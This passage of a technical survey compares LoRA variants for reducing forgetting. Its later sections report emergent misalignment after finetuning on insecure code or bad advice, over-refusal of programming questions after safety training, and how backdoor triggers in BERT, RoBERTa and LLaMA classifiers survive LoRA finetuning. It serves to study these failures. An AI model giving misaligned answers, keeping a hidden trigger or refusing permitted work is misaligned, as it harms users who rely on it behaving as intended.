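where the norms are Frobenius norms. The first term is zero when every row of A is perpendicular to every column of P. The update then ignores all m preset input directions, whatever B is. The second term keeps the output change out of the m preset output directions. Because this is a penalty and not a hard constraint, CLoRA guarantees nothing exactly unless the penalty reaches zero.

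Lu and colleagues tested m from 128 to 2048 on Llama-2-7B, using the same common-sense questions and measurements of output change as in their comparison of ranks. All the models in the table have rank 32. The L2 penalty is a simple control that adds a multiple of the squared entries of A and B to the loss, without favoring any direction.

| Method | Spectral norm | Output change | New tasks (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
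|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | – | – | – | 34.91 | 18.56 |
| LoRA | 22.63 | 0.79 | 79.9 | 26.69 | 14.46 |
| CLoRA, m = 128 | 10.84 | 0.36 | 80.7 | 30.82 | 12.07 |
| CLoRA, m = 256 | 10.25 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 31.92 | 17.81 |
| L2 penalty | 2.07 | 0.29 | 80.8 | 32.93 | 16.59 |
| CLoRA, m = 512 | 8.19 | 0.27 | 82.0 | 34.32 | 17.00 |
| CLoRA, m = 1024 | 6.64 | 0.21 | 82.6 | 36.49 | 19.52 |
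| CLoRA, m = 2048 | 5.00 | 0.14 | 83.7 | 38.67 | 20.59 |

From top to bottom, the BIG-Bench Hard score rises each time the output change falls. The L2 penalty fits this order, between two versions of CLoRA, so the output change predicts the score about equally well whether or not the method chose directions. MMLU-Pro scores are noisier, and CLoRA with m = 128 did worse on it than plain LoRA.

Most of CLoRA's effect on the output seems to come from smaller updates. Between LoRA and CLoRA with m = 2048, the output change fell by a factor of 5.6. The spectral norm fell by a factor of 4.5, which leaves a factor of only about 1.25 for poorer alignment with the inputs. (These are ratios of averages, so they are rough.)

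At width 4096, a random 2048-dimensional subspace contains about half the squared length of any given activation. An update that ignores this subspace can still respond to a component about 71% as long as the whole activation. This is equally true for old and new activations because P is unrelated to either, so the penalty cannot favour old inputs over new ones by its choice of directions.

The penalty may also slow training. Since P is random, the penalty's gradient affects every entry of A. Because Adam rescales gradients entry by entry, a large penalty gradient can shrink the steps that the task gradient produces, much as a lower learning rate would. Lu and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, which was 0.0003 for all methods on this model.

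Lu and colleagues interpret the spectral norm as a measure of capacity, and conclude that CLoRA restricts the output change with less loss of capacity than the L2 penalty. But the L2 model scored higher than LoRA on the new tasks with less than a tenth of its norm, so learning them evidently didn't require a large norm. They also tried only two strengths for the L2 penalty, 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the larger one prevented effective finetuning. A value in between might have matched the better versions of CLoRA.

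CLoRA's best BIG-Bench Hard score is almost 4 points above the original model's 34.91%. Preserving old outputs cannot explain this gain, since a model with unchanged outputs would get the same score as the original. Finetuning must have taught the model something useful for the benchmark, perhaps a better way of answering multiple-choice questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLoRA extracts generally useful knowledge from the training data. Because the benchmark measures retention and transfer together, some of the 12-point gap between LoRA and CLoRA may come from transfer.

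The common-sense scores also rose with m, so the strongest constraint gave the best results on both old and new tasks. That would make sense if the plain LoRA run was too aggressive. After maths training, CLoRA's GSM8K score peaked at a smaller m. It was 64.3%, 64.6% and 63.5% with m = 64, 128 and 256, compared with 60.6% for LoRA.

### Directions taken from the weights

Choosing the directions from the singular value decomposition of W is less arbitrary. MiLoRA and OPLoRA are based on the assumption that the singular directions with the largest singular values carry the most important knowledge, and are designed to limit changes to those directions.

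MiLoRA does this only through its starting point. Let U₋, S₋ and V₋ hold the r weakest output directions, singular values and input directions of W. In the formulas that He and colleagues give, converted to the notation used here, training begins from

B₀ = U₋S₋^½ and A₀ = S₋^½V₋ᵀ,

and the frozen part becomes W − B₀A₀, so the model starts out unchanged. Nothing holds A in the weak directions after that. Training activations can pull it towards W's strongest directions from the first step, because B is not zero.

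In Lu and colleagues' experiment, MiLoRA ended with a slightly larger update than LoRA and a larger output change (0.92 compared with 0.79). It scored 1.6 points lower than LoRA on BIG-Bench Hard and 3.3 points higher on MMLU-Pro. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* reports that MiLoRA kept 2.1 points more than LoRA on the old tasks and learned the new one equally well. A starting point that training can move away from may help in some runs, but it does not reliably protect against forgetting.

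OPLoRA enforces its constraint throughout training. It computes the m strongest output directions U and input directions V of W, and defines the update as

ΔW = γ(I − UUᵀ)BA(I − VVᵀ).

The right factor removes the part of the input along the protected input directions, and the left factor removes the part of the output along the protected output directions. For a protected pair uᵢ and vᵢ with singular value sᵢ, this gives ΔWvᵢ = 0 and uᵢᵀΔW = 0, so (W + ΔW)vᵢ is still sᵢuᵢ. The update therefore leaves all m protected components of W unchanged, whatever the values of A and B.

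Both projections are necessary. With only the left one, the update could still add new output to s₁u₁ for an input along v₁. With only the right one, other inputs could start producing output along u₁, which would alter the singular vectors.

The guarantee does not keep the protected components the strongest, because the update can grow beyond s₁ in the remaining directions and create an intruder dimension. More importantly, it covers directions that W amplifies, and old activations may lie in other directions.

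Suppose W has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the old activations are all close to (0.1, 5). OPLoRA with m = 1 protects the input direction (1, 0), which holds 0.04% of their squared length. An update with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) satisfies both constraints, yet it changes the output from (1, 5) to (1, 10). The top singular vectors of W give the input directions that the layer amplifies most, even if the old activations rarely contain them, whereas C describes the activations that occur. The directions that dominate W and C probably overlap, because pretraining builds W from gradients whose rows are combinations of activations, but they need not match.

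As a formula, the share of the update that *OPLoRA* treats as a risk to old knowledge is

ρ = ‖UUᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²,

with Frobenius norms. If ΔW = u₂v₁ᵀ and m = 1, then ρ is zero, although the update changes the output for W's strongest input direction. Since ρ is a ratio, doubling the update also leaves it the same. The paper reports that methods with lower ρ retained more, but it compares only a handful of methods, using ρ from a single query matrix in the model's first layer. OPLoRA's own value is close to zero by construction (0.003 with m = 128, because the decomposition is approximate), so it is not independent evidence that the method works.

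The retention results are modest. The table averages the separate scores that *OPLoRA* reports on three benchmarks outside each finetuning task. The benchmarks differ between tasks, and OPLoRA protects 128 directions.

| Finetuned on | Model | LoRA (%) | MiLoRA (%) | OPLoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama-2-7B | 30.8 | 29.4 | 31.3 |
| Common sense | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 29.6 | 49.9 |
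| Maths | Llama-2-7B | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| Code | Llama-2-7B | 56.1 | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

OPLoRA beat LoRA in all six cases, by 0.4 to 0.8 points in five and by 2.0 points in the other. It usually learned the new task at least as well. For example, after maths training, Llama-2-7B scored 49.4% on GSM8K with OPLoRA and 44.9% with LoRA. The consistency is encouraging, but the tables don't include scores for the models before finetuning, so it is unclear how much forgetting there was to prevent.

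One set of OPLoRA results looks like an error. With 16 protected directions, its three retention scores for Llama-2-7B after common-sense training are 29.08, 20.2 and 43.06, identical to LoRA's. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match exactly on all three benchmarks. MiLoRA's low average in the second row comes mainly from one programming test, on which MiLoRA scored 2.6% and LoRA 58.6%. A gap that large suggests that MiLoRA's training became unstable or that the model stopped producing usable programs. The paper used the same settings for all methods.

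Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether W's strongest directions should get special protection. They replaced CLoRA's random directions with the strongest or the weakest singular directions of W and kept everything else the same. The table gives the average score on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. The original model averaged 26.7% and plain LoRA 20.6%.

| Protected directions | Random (%) | Strongest in W (%) | Weakest in W (%) |
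|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 21.5 | 25.4 | 25.6 |
| 256 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| 512 | 25.7 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| 1024 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 28.0 |
| 2048 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 30.7 |

Protecting the strongest directions worked about as well as protecting the weakest, and each was ahead in some rows. The number of protected directions mattered far more than which ones they were. These results are hard to reconcile with the assumption behind MiLoRA and OPLoRA that the strongest directions hold most of the old knowledge, at least for these benchmarks. If they did, protecting them should have worked much better than protecting the weakest.

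### Directions taken from old activations

The expected output change depends on the activations, so a method can use them to choose which directions the update ignores. Continual learning methods did this before LoRA became common. In 2021 Saha, Garg and Roy introduced gradient projection memory, which records a network's activations after each task, stores their main directions, and removes those directions from the gradients of later tasks. InfLoRA, which Liang and Li introduced in 2024, applies this idea to LoRA. Before each new task, it picks input directions that the new task uses and that are orthogonal to the stored directions of earlier tasks. It builds one LoRA factor from them, freezes it, and trains only the other.

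Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, apply similar reasoning to a pretrained model that learns a single task. Let the columns of X be activations recorded on old data. If AX = 0, then

(W + γBA)X = WX + γB(AX) = WX,

which is the guarantee that a frozen A gives for any B, now applied to chosen inputs. If the condition held at every adapted matrix, the induction argument for the whole model would apply to these texts.

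This is rarely possible with real activations. Tang and colleagues record activations on 256 examples from NQ Open, a set of factual questions, with up to 1,024 tokens each. That could give more than 260,000 columns, which probably span all 4096 dimensions and leave A = 0 as the only exact solution. LoRA-Null therefore uses the r directions along which the recorded activations are smallest. It projects W onto these directions, splits the result into the starting values of A and B, and subtracts their product from the frozen weights.

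With A frozen, the formula for the expected output change gives a bound. The r chosen directions are the eigenvectors of C with the smallest eigenvalues. Let c be the largest of those r eigenvalues. Every input direction of the trained change ΔW is a combination of the chosen ones, so

E‖ΔWx‖² ≤ c‖ΔW‖²,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. For random directions, c is replaced by the average eigenvalue of C. If the average is 1 and c is 0.01, the typical output change is at most a tenth as large as for a random update of the same size.

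Unlike the exact guarantee, this bound depends on B. Tang and colleagues write that AX ≈ 0 implies BAX ≈ 0 for arbitrary B, but a large enough B can make BAX large whenever AX is not exactly zero. The new task's activations may also be small along the chosen directions. The update must then grow to learn the task, which reduces the protection.

Tang and colleagues tested two versions of LoRA-Null, one that trains A and one that freezes it. They also tested LoRA-FA, which freezes a random A. With ordinary LoRA, these cover all four combinations of random or chosen directions and a trained or frozen A. All four runs in the table have rank 128. TriviaQA and NQ Open measure factual knowledge, and HumanEval measures programming.

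| Starting A | A during training | TriviaQA (%) | NQ Open (%) | GSM8K (%) | TriviaQA (%) | NQ Open (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | **Llama-2-7B, maths** | | | **Llama-3-8B, code** | | |
| Before finetuning | – | 52.5 | 18.8 | – | 63.3 | 13.8 | – |
| Random | Trained | 46.0 | 1.2 | 43.0 | 60.2 | 11.6 | 45.3 |
| Random | Frozen | 45.0 | 3.1 | 35.6 | 62.8 | 15.9 | 40.4 |
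| Chosen | Trained | 50.0 | 8.0 | 44.4 | 61.4 | 12.7 | 48.8 |
| Chosen | Frozen | 51.0 | 9.8 | 39.7 | 61.8 | 12.8 | 45.7 |

The maths results are good evidence that the choice of directions matters. With A frozen, the model kept 6 points more on TriviaQA with the chosen directions than with random ones, and almost 7 points more on NQ Open. It also learned more maths, so it did not retain more because it had learned less. The chosen directions also did better in the same maths comparison on Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, though by only 1 to 2 points on TriviaQA.

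The code results go the other way. In Llama-3-8B, a frozen random A kept more on both knowledge tests than either version of LoRA-Null. It also scored 5 points lower on HumanEval than the frozen chosen A, so the methods may only be at different points on the same tradeoff between learning and retention. The result still counts against LoRA-Null, because retention is its main purpose.

If A is trained, the guarantee no longer holds, because A's rows can pick up components along old activations. Tang and colleagues argue that this version still preserves knowledge because the frozen part, W − B₀A₀, gives almost the same outputs on X as W does. But the layer's output also includes the trained product BA, which can change the output on X. The trained version still kept most of the benefit in the maths experiment, possibly because A often stays close to its starting value, as it does in ordinary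 LoRA.

Even with A frozen, Llama-2-7B lost almost half its score on NQ Open, the dataset that supplied the protected activations. This may be because the null space is only approximate and the inputs from earlier layers have changed. The scoring could also contribute, because it requires an exact match with the reference answer, and a model trained on long maths solutions may answer factual questions in a different form. Changes in answer style can also raise scores. Llama-3-8B's score on WebQS, another set of factual questions, rose from 13.7% to 20.5% after instruction tuning with plain LoRA.

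LoRA-Null ignores the new task when it chooses directions. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, take both tasks into account, and use the outputs of the original layer instead of its inputs. Let C₊ be the second-moment matrix of those outputs on the new task, and C₋ the same for the knowledge to be kept. SC-LoRA computes

(1 − β)C₊ − βC₋

and takes the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix Q. These are directions in which the new task's outputs are large and the old outputs small, and β sets the balance between the two aims. Training starts from B = Q and A = QᵀW, with W − QQᵀW frozen.

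Choosing output directions also influences which inputs the adapter responds to. Since Ax = QᵀWx, the initial A produces a small result when an input's original output, Wx, has little component along Q. But Luo and colleagues train both factors, and they acknowledge that nothing strongly constrains the update after initialization. Their estimate of C₋ can also miss old outputs, because it sums the outputs for the tokens in a sample before computing the matrix. For example, if two tokens have outputs of 3 and −3 along some direction, the outputs cancel and the direction appears unused.

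The experiments used Llama-2-7B, trained at rank 128 on 100,000 maths problems, with 256 NQ Open examples to represent the old knowledge. Each result comes from a single run.

| Method | TriviaQA (%) | NQ Open (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 52.5 | 18.9 | – |
| LoRA | 46.8 | 1.1 | 41.8 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0 | 44.3 | 5.2 | 53.5 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.5 | 48.9 | 7.7 | 53.4 |
| SC-LoRA, β = 0.8 | 50.5 | 10.6 | 52.5 |

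The three SC-LoRA rows have the same rank, learning rate and training data, and differ only in their starting directions. Giving more weight to old knowledge raised TriviaQA by 6 points and NQ Open by 5, and lowered GSM8K by 1. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with LoRA, though β may also affect the size of the update, because B gets smaller gradients when A starts with smaller entries. Luo and colleagues do not report the final norms of the updates.

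All these runs used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is low for LoRA and probably explains its poor maths score. A higher rate would help LoRA learn more maths but is unlikely to reduce its forgetting, so the comparison with LoRA is still hard to dismiss.

SC-LoRA and LoRA-Null have access to examples of the old knowledge, which gives them an advantage over plain LoRA that is unrelated to null spaces. Neither paper compares its method against the obvious alternative of mixing those 256 examples into the finetuning data, so it is unclear whether using the examples to choose directions is better than training on them.

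### Limiting the size instead

If smaller updates explain most of the benefit, one could limit the update's size directly, without restricting its directions. The easiest way is to lower the learning rate, which did better than threshold-based scaling in Xie and Alanwar's test on Mistral.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests four learning rates on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify images in categories it was never trained to recognise. Retention is the share of CLIP's original accuracy on such categories that remains after finetuning. With full finetuning on satellite images (EuroSAT), retention fell from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest. With LoRA on the same images, retention also fell steadily as the rate rose. With LoRA on images of pet breeds, it stayed between 97.7% and 100.8%, so a lower rate had little forgetting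 to prevent.

The learning rate may not explain all of LoRA's advantage, however. At similar accuracy on the satellite images, LoRA retained 86.4% and full finetuning 41.2%. (Their accuracies were 95.2% and 97.2%.)

Spectral clipping limits the size more directly. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, published in August 2026, writes the update as UΣVᵀ and trains all three factors. A penalty keeps the columns of U and V close to perpendicular, so the entries of Σ act as singular values. Training limits each of them to a range between zero and a cap, which the method takes from a chosen quantile of W's own singular values. The input directions in V remain free. (The paper calls the method SCLoRA, which is unrelated to SC-LoRA.)

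The table compares it with LoRA. For RoBERTa-base, the old-task score is accuracy on BookCorpus, part of the pretraining data (higher is better). For Llama-2-7B, it is perplexity on C4, a collection of web text (lower is better).

| Model and new task | Method | Spectral norm | New task (%) | Old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, MRPC | Before finetuning | – | – | 61.6% |
| | LoRA | 3.39 | 89.1 | 3.8% |
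| | Spectral clipping | 0.94 | 90.3 | 32.0% |
| RoBERTa-base, SST-2 | LoRA | 12.12 | 94.8 | 32.4% |
| | Spectral clipping | 0.45 | 95.4 | 51.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, common sense | Before finetuning | – | – | 7.6 |
| | LoRA | 21.46 | 77.6 | 15.3 |
| | Spectral clipping | 8.70 | 81.0 | 10.7 |

In all three cases, the smaller update learned slightly more and forgot much less. The method uses no information about old activations and does not protect any chosen input directions, so this is strong evidence that better retention does not require a well-placed null space.

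For MRPC, the paper also tested a version with trainable singular values and perpendicular directions but no clipping. It scored 17.6% on BookCorpus, so about half of the improvement over LoRA came from how the update is parameterized and trained rather than from clipping. The norms of that version's final updates would show whether they were already smaller than LoRA's.

The results also show that forgetting depends on more than the size of the update. LoRA's update for SST-2 had more than three times the norm of its update for MRPC, yet the SST-2 model kept far more of its old accuracy. The two updates must differ in some other way, such as in their directions or in how they are spread over the layers.

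The paper's theoretical argument for clipping is weak. It gives an upper bound on how well the finetuned weights still fit the pretraining data, and this bound falls as the update grows, at a rate proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. That eigenvalue is zero if some change to the weights leaves the model's predictions on the pretraining data the same. An update that maps every activation from that data to zero is such a change, so when one exists, the bound doesn't depend on the size of the update.

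DeLoRA, which He and colleagues describe in their survey, also limits the size of the update. It rescales each of the r terms in the update to the same strength, so the spectral norm of the update is at most λ times that of W. But λ is trainable, so the limit can grow during training unless something else constrains λ.

### Comparisons with a tuned baseline

*Learning Rate Matters* reviewed 64 papers that introduce a LoRA variant and found that 46 compared it with plain LoRA at a single fixed learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

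This can determine which method performs best. The table gives the paper's maths scores for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, at rank 128 and batch size 64, averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | MiLoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.0006 | 20.5 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5 | 20.0 | 20.7 |

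PiSSA seems to beat LoRA by 3 points at a learning rate of 0.0002, but it loses by more than 4 at 0.0011. When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA, MiLoRA and LoRA score within a point of one another. *Learning Rate Matters* attributes the difference in best rates to the methods' starting values. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss curved about ten times as sharply around PiSSA's starting values as around LoRA's, and about twice as sharply around MiLoRA's. PiSSA's best learning rate was about 10 times lower than LoRA's, and MiLoRA's was about 3.2 times lower.

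The same problem affects comparisons of forgetting. At a given learning rate, a method that starts where the loss curves more sharply tends to change the model more, which could be mistaken for an effect of its choice of directions. OPLoRA's comparison with MiLoRA and PiSSA has this weakness, and the programming test on which MiLoRA collapsed may have it too. *Learning Rate Matters* measured only performance on the new tasks, so it does not settle how much the methods forget. It mentions retention as a possible advantage of some variants.

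Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method in their retention comparison, in which plain LoRA usually forgot the least. MiLoRA forgot the least in only one of the 12 settings. Its average position was 3.4, where 1 is the least forgetting and 6 the most, and PiSSA's was 5.3. PiSSA's poor result fits the idea that starting from W's strongest directions is harmful, but MiLoRA's result does not support the idea that starting from the weakest ones is protective. The study did not include CLoRA, OPLoRA, LoRA-Null or SC-LoRA, and none of the papers that introduced them compared retention with plain LoRA over a range of learning rates on the benchmarks described here.

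## Effects on safety training and hidden behaviours

Finetuning can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. A model may keep its maths scores but start giving dangerous advice, or it may retain a hidden behaviour that its users wanted to remove. If a large null space were enough to prevent forgetting, it would preserve both the model's skills and its behaviour.

### Misaligned answers after rank-one updates

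Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models finetuned on a narrow set of harmful examples can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they named emergent misalignment. Their examples paired ordinary coding requests with code that contained unmentioned security flaws. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 of these examples, using full finetuning and LoRA at several ranks. They then sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code, and a second language model judged each answer.

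| Method | Coherent and misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 1 | 10.4 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 7.4 |
| LoRA, r = 32 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, r = 64 | 1.3 |
| Full finetuning | 0.1 |

At rank 1, each update depended on only one dimension of its input, yet about a tenth of the answers were misaligned. The models with the largest null spaces changed their behaviour the most. Higher-rank models answered in code more often, but the share of misaligned answers also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

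The ranking comes from one run per rank. In four further runs at rank 32, misalignment averaged 3.4%, compared with 0.3% for full finetuning, and one of the LoRA runs stayed near zero. The scale γ may also have varied with rank, because this version of LoRA sets it to α/√r. If α stayed at 64, γ fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

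A more extreme test uses a single rank-1 adapter in the whole model, a setup that Turner, Soligo and colleagues introduced in 2025. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, risky financial advice and a large α of 256. The share of misaligned answers still rose sharply.

Training on safe financial advice then seemed to realign the model within 40 examples and make it resistant to further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

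### How one direction can affect every prompt

A rank-1 update changes a layer's output by

ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)b,

where a is the single row of A, written as a column vector, and b is the single column of B. The number aᵀx measures how much of the input lies along a, and the layer adds that multiple of b. If μ is the average activation, the change splits into two parts:

ΔWx = γ(aᵀμ)b + γaᵀ(x − μ)b.

The first part is the same for every token, so if it dominates, the adapter works like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If aᵀμ is close to zero, the adapter works more like a detector that adds b only for inputs with a certain feature, much as a rank-one factual edit responds mainly to one subject.

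In the four-dimensional example, the update with a = (1, 0, 0, 0) shifted every old output by the same 5b. Such a shift can change the model's behaviour on every prompt if later layers respond to the direction b.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-64 adapter on one feedforward matrix of Gemma 3 12B for tasks such as consistently choosing the risky option. They compared how the adapter changed the output for 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine between any two changes was almost always close to 1 or −1. The adapter could have used 64 output directions but mostly used one, even on text unlike its training data, so its effect was close to that of a fixed vector.

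This doesn't make the adapter identical to a fixed vector, because cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of a change. Vectors that Wang and colleagues extracted from the adapters also worked less reliably than the adapters. Vectors they trained directly and added only at chosen tokens matched or outperformed LoRA on the tasks without a hidden trigger.

A fixed vector can also cause some emergent misalignment, but the effect depends on the model it is added to. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the base model, which had not been trained on the insecure code, made 3.6% of its answers misaligned, compared with 0.9% for a random direction of the same length. The same direction had no effect on the instruction-tuned model at a strength where a direction built by another method made 11.5% of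 answers misaligned.

### Rank, training data and misalignment

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment rose with rank in smaller models (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*). They adapted the query and value matrices of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using data that included insecure code and bad medical advice. The last column gives the change in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions.

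| Model | Misaligned, r = 4 (%) | r = 16 (%) | r = 128 (%) | TruthfulQA, r = 128 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27 | 33 | −3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 37 | 36 | −18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 10 | 23 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 19 | 25 | −12.3 |

These results come from one run per setting, and the rank-4 adapters may have learned less from their 1,000 examples. Full finetuning on two other harmful datasets also produced misalignment, at average rates of 20% to 34% depending on the model and the data.

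The training data probably explain part of the conflict. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, misalignment was 25% with rank-32 LoRA and 22% with full finetuning. They suggest that a low-rank adapter can't easily learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a general tendency to misbehave that already exists in the model. Bad medical advice may be close enough to that tendency for both methods to strengthen it. This explanation is plausible for the 32-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't explain why the smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low rank.

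They also tested whether full finetuning avoided misalignment on insecure code because its updates were too large. Penalising the distance from the original weights left misalignment at about 1% or less, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code. Update size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

Nghiem and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts about extreme sports, with either reckless or careful answers. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7% to 26%, depending on the model, and the careful ones to 0.5% at most. Both sets of updates had the same maximum rank, so the size of the null space cannot explain the difference.

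### Safety training of reasoning models

The results for LoRA are better when the new task is safety itself. Training models to reason at length before answering often weakens their refusal of harmful requests. Further training can restore refusals, but it often lowers reasoning scores. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats this loss of general ability as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

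In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. They measured safety on 310 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and reasoning on tests of maths, science and programming. Full finetuning made the models much safer but lowered their reasoning scores. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the original, with slight drops for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and the 8-billion-parameter model on maths.

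Across checkpoints of the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best tradeoff between safety and maths of all the ranks tested, and nearly the best between safety and science. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three feedforward matrices, worked at least as well as adapting all three. Adapting that matrix in only 16 middle layers worked almost as well as adapting it in all 48.

The comparison may be unfair to full finetuning, because both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, and a rate that suits LoRA may be too high for full finetuning. The training data contained only requests that the model should refuse, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman note that the fully finetuned models often refused to answer programming questions. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may therefore be excessive refusal. Mixing harmless requests into the training data might prevent this.

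Their theory suggests why low rank itself could reduce forgetting. In a linear model, suppose the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions, but the new task's inputs contain a little noise along the old ones. The correct answers don't depend on this noise, so the best weights for the new task are zero in the old directions. Full finetuning run to convergence therefore erases the old task completely.

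A LoRA update has a limited number of directions and uses them first to fit the new task. If it has e directions left over, training uses them to cancel the strongest components of the old weights. The loss on the old task is then at most about

C·e/D,

where C is the loss of a model that outputs zero for every old input, and D is the stable rank of the old weights. With one spare direction, this limit is 0.8% of C if D = 118.5, but 83% if D = 1.2. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task needs few directions and the old ability is spread over many.

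However, the result describes training that has fully converged. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the new task's signal, gradient descent with small steps removes 99% of the error in the new task's weights before it erases 5% of the old weights. Stopping there would protect the old weights in full finetuning too, so the theory does not show that LoRA is necessary.

LoRA also lost its advantage in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, where it gave no good tradeoff between refusal and instruction following. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that this is because instruction following has a lower stable rank than reasoning. The model was also much smaller than the other three, which could explain the result too, and their experiments did not separate the two explanations.

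### Why LoRA can leave a backdoor in place

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker can build one into a model before publishing it, and users may hope that finetuning on clean data will remove it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studied this with text classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. Before finetuning, over 95% of inputs with the trigger received the attacker's chosen label.

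Their analysis uses a single linear layer that gives each class a score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the score of the attacker's class. For an input with the trigger, the backdoor makes the margin negative, and finetuning removes the backdoor if it makes the margin positive. The finetuned matrix is W + sBA, where s takes the place of γ. Let σ_W and σ_BA be the spectral norms of W and BA, and assume that all inputs have length 1. Three numbers between 0 and 1 then describe the margins:

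- ρ_bd is how strongly W favours the attacker's class when the trigger is present.
- ρ_cl is how strongly BA favours the correct class on clean inputs.
- ρ_tr is how much adding the trigger can change BA's contribution.

The model chooses the correct class over the attacker's if ρ_cl is greater than ρ_tr and

s > [ρ_bd/(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_W/σ_BA).

For example, suppose ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.4 and ρ_tr = 0.15, and W has 20 times the spectral norm of BA. Then s must exceed 40, whereas the training settings in the experiments gave values of 1 or 2. (The proof needs ρ_bd to be the backdoor's maximum strength, although the paper's assumption defines it as a minimum.)

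The update doesn't have to respond to the trigger. If ρ_tr = 0, the trigger's contribution through W is unchanged, and the update has to outweigh it with evidence for the correct class. An update that cancelled the trigger's effect directly could be weaker, but training on clean data doesn't favour one.

Luong and Chen found that the largest singular values of LoRA updates were far smaller than those of the original weights. When they scaled up a trained LoRA update in LLaMA by increasing the scaling factor s, the backdoor persisted until s was high and then weakened sharply. At s = 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell.

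### Making the update stronger

Their remedy, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the original weights' contribution, so the adapter has to do more of the classification. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the singular directions of W. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its spectral norm matches that of W.

The table gives the share of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label after finetuning on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The trigger was either a rare string of letters or a fixed sentence.

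| Model | Trigger | Full finetuning (%) | LoRA (%) | RoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | String | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| RoBERTa | String | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA | String | 33.7 | 100.0 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2 | 100.0 | 11.9 |

RoRA's accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 91.7% and 96.0%. Its updates also have low rank, so low rank alone cannot explain why backdoors survive LoRA. Full finetuning often failed to remove them too. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, full finetuning left the attack success rate at 98% or more in every case. RoRA reduced the rate to between 5% and 30% for the string trigger, but only to 60% in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa for the sentence trigger.

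The comparison favours RoRA somewhat, because its scores are the best of several runs, while the scores for LoRA and full finetuning come from an earlier paper. The gaps between RoRA and LoRA on SST-2 are probably too large to be explained by this alone.

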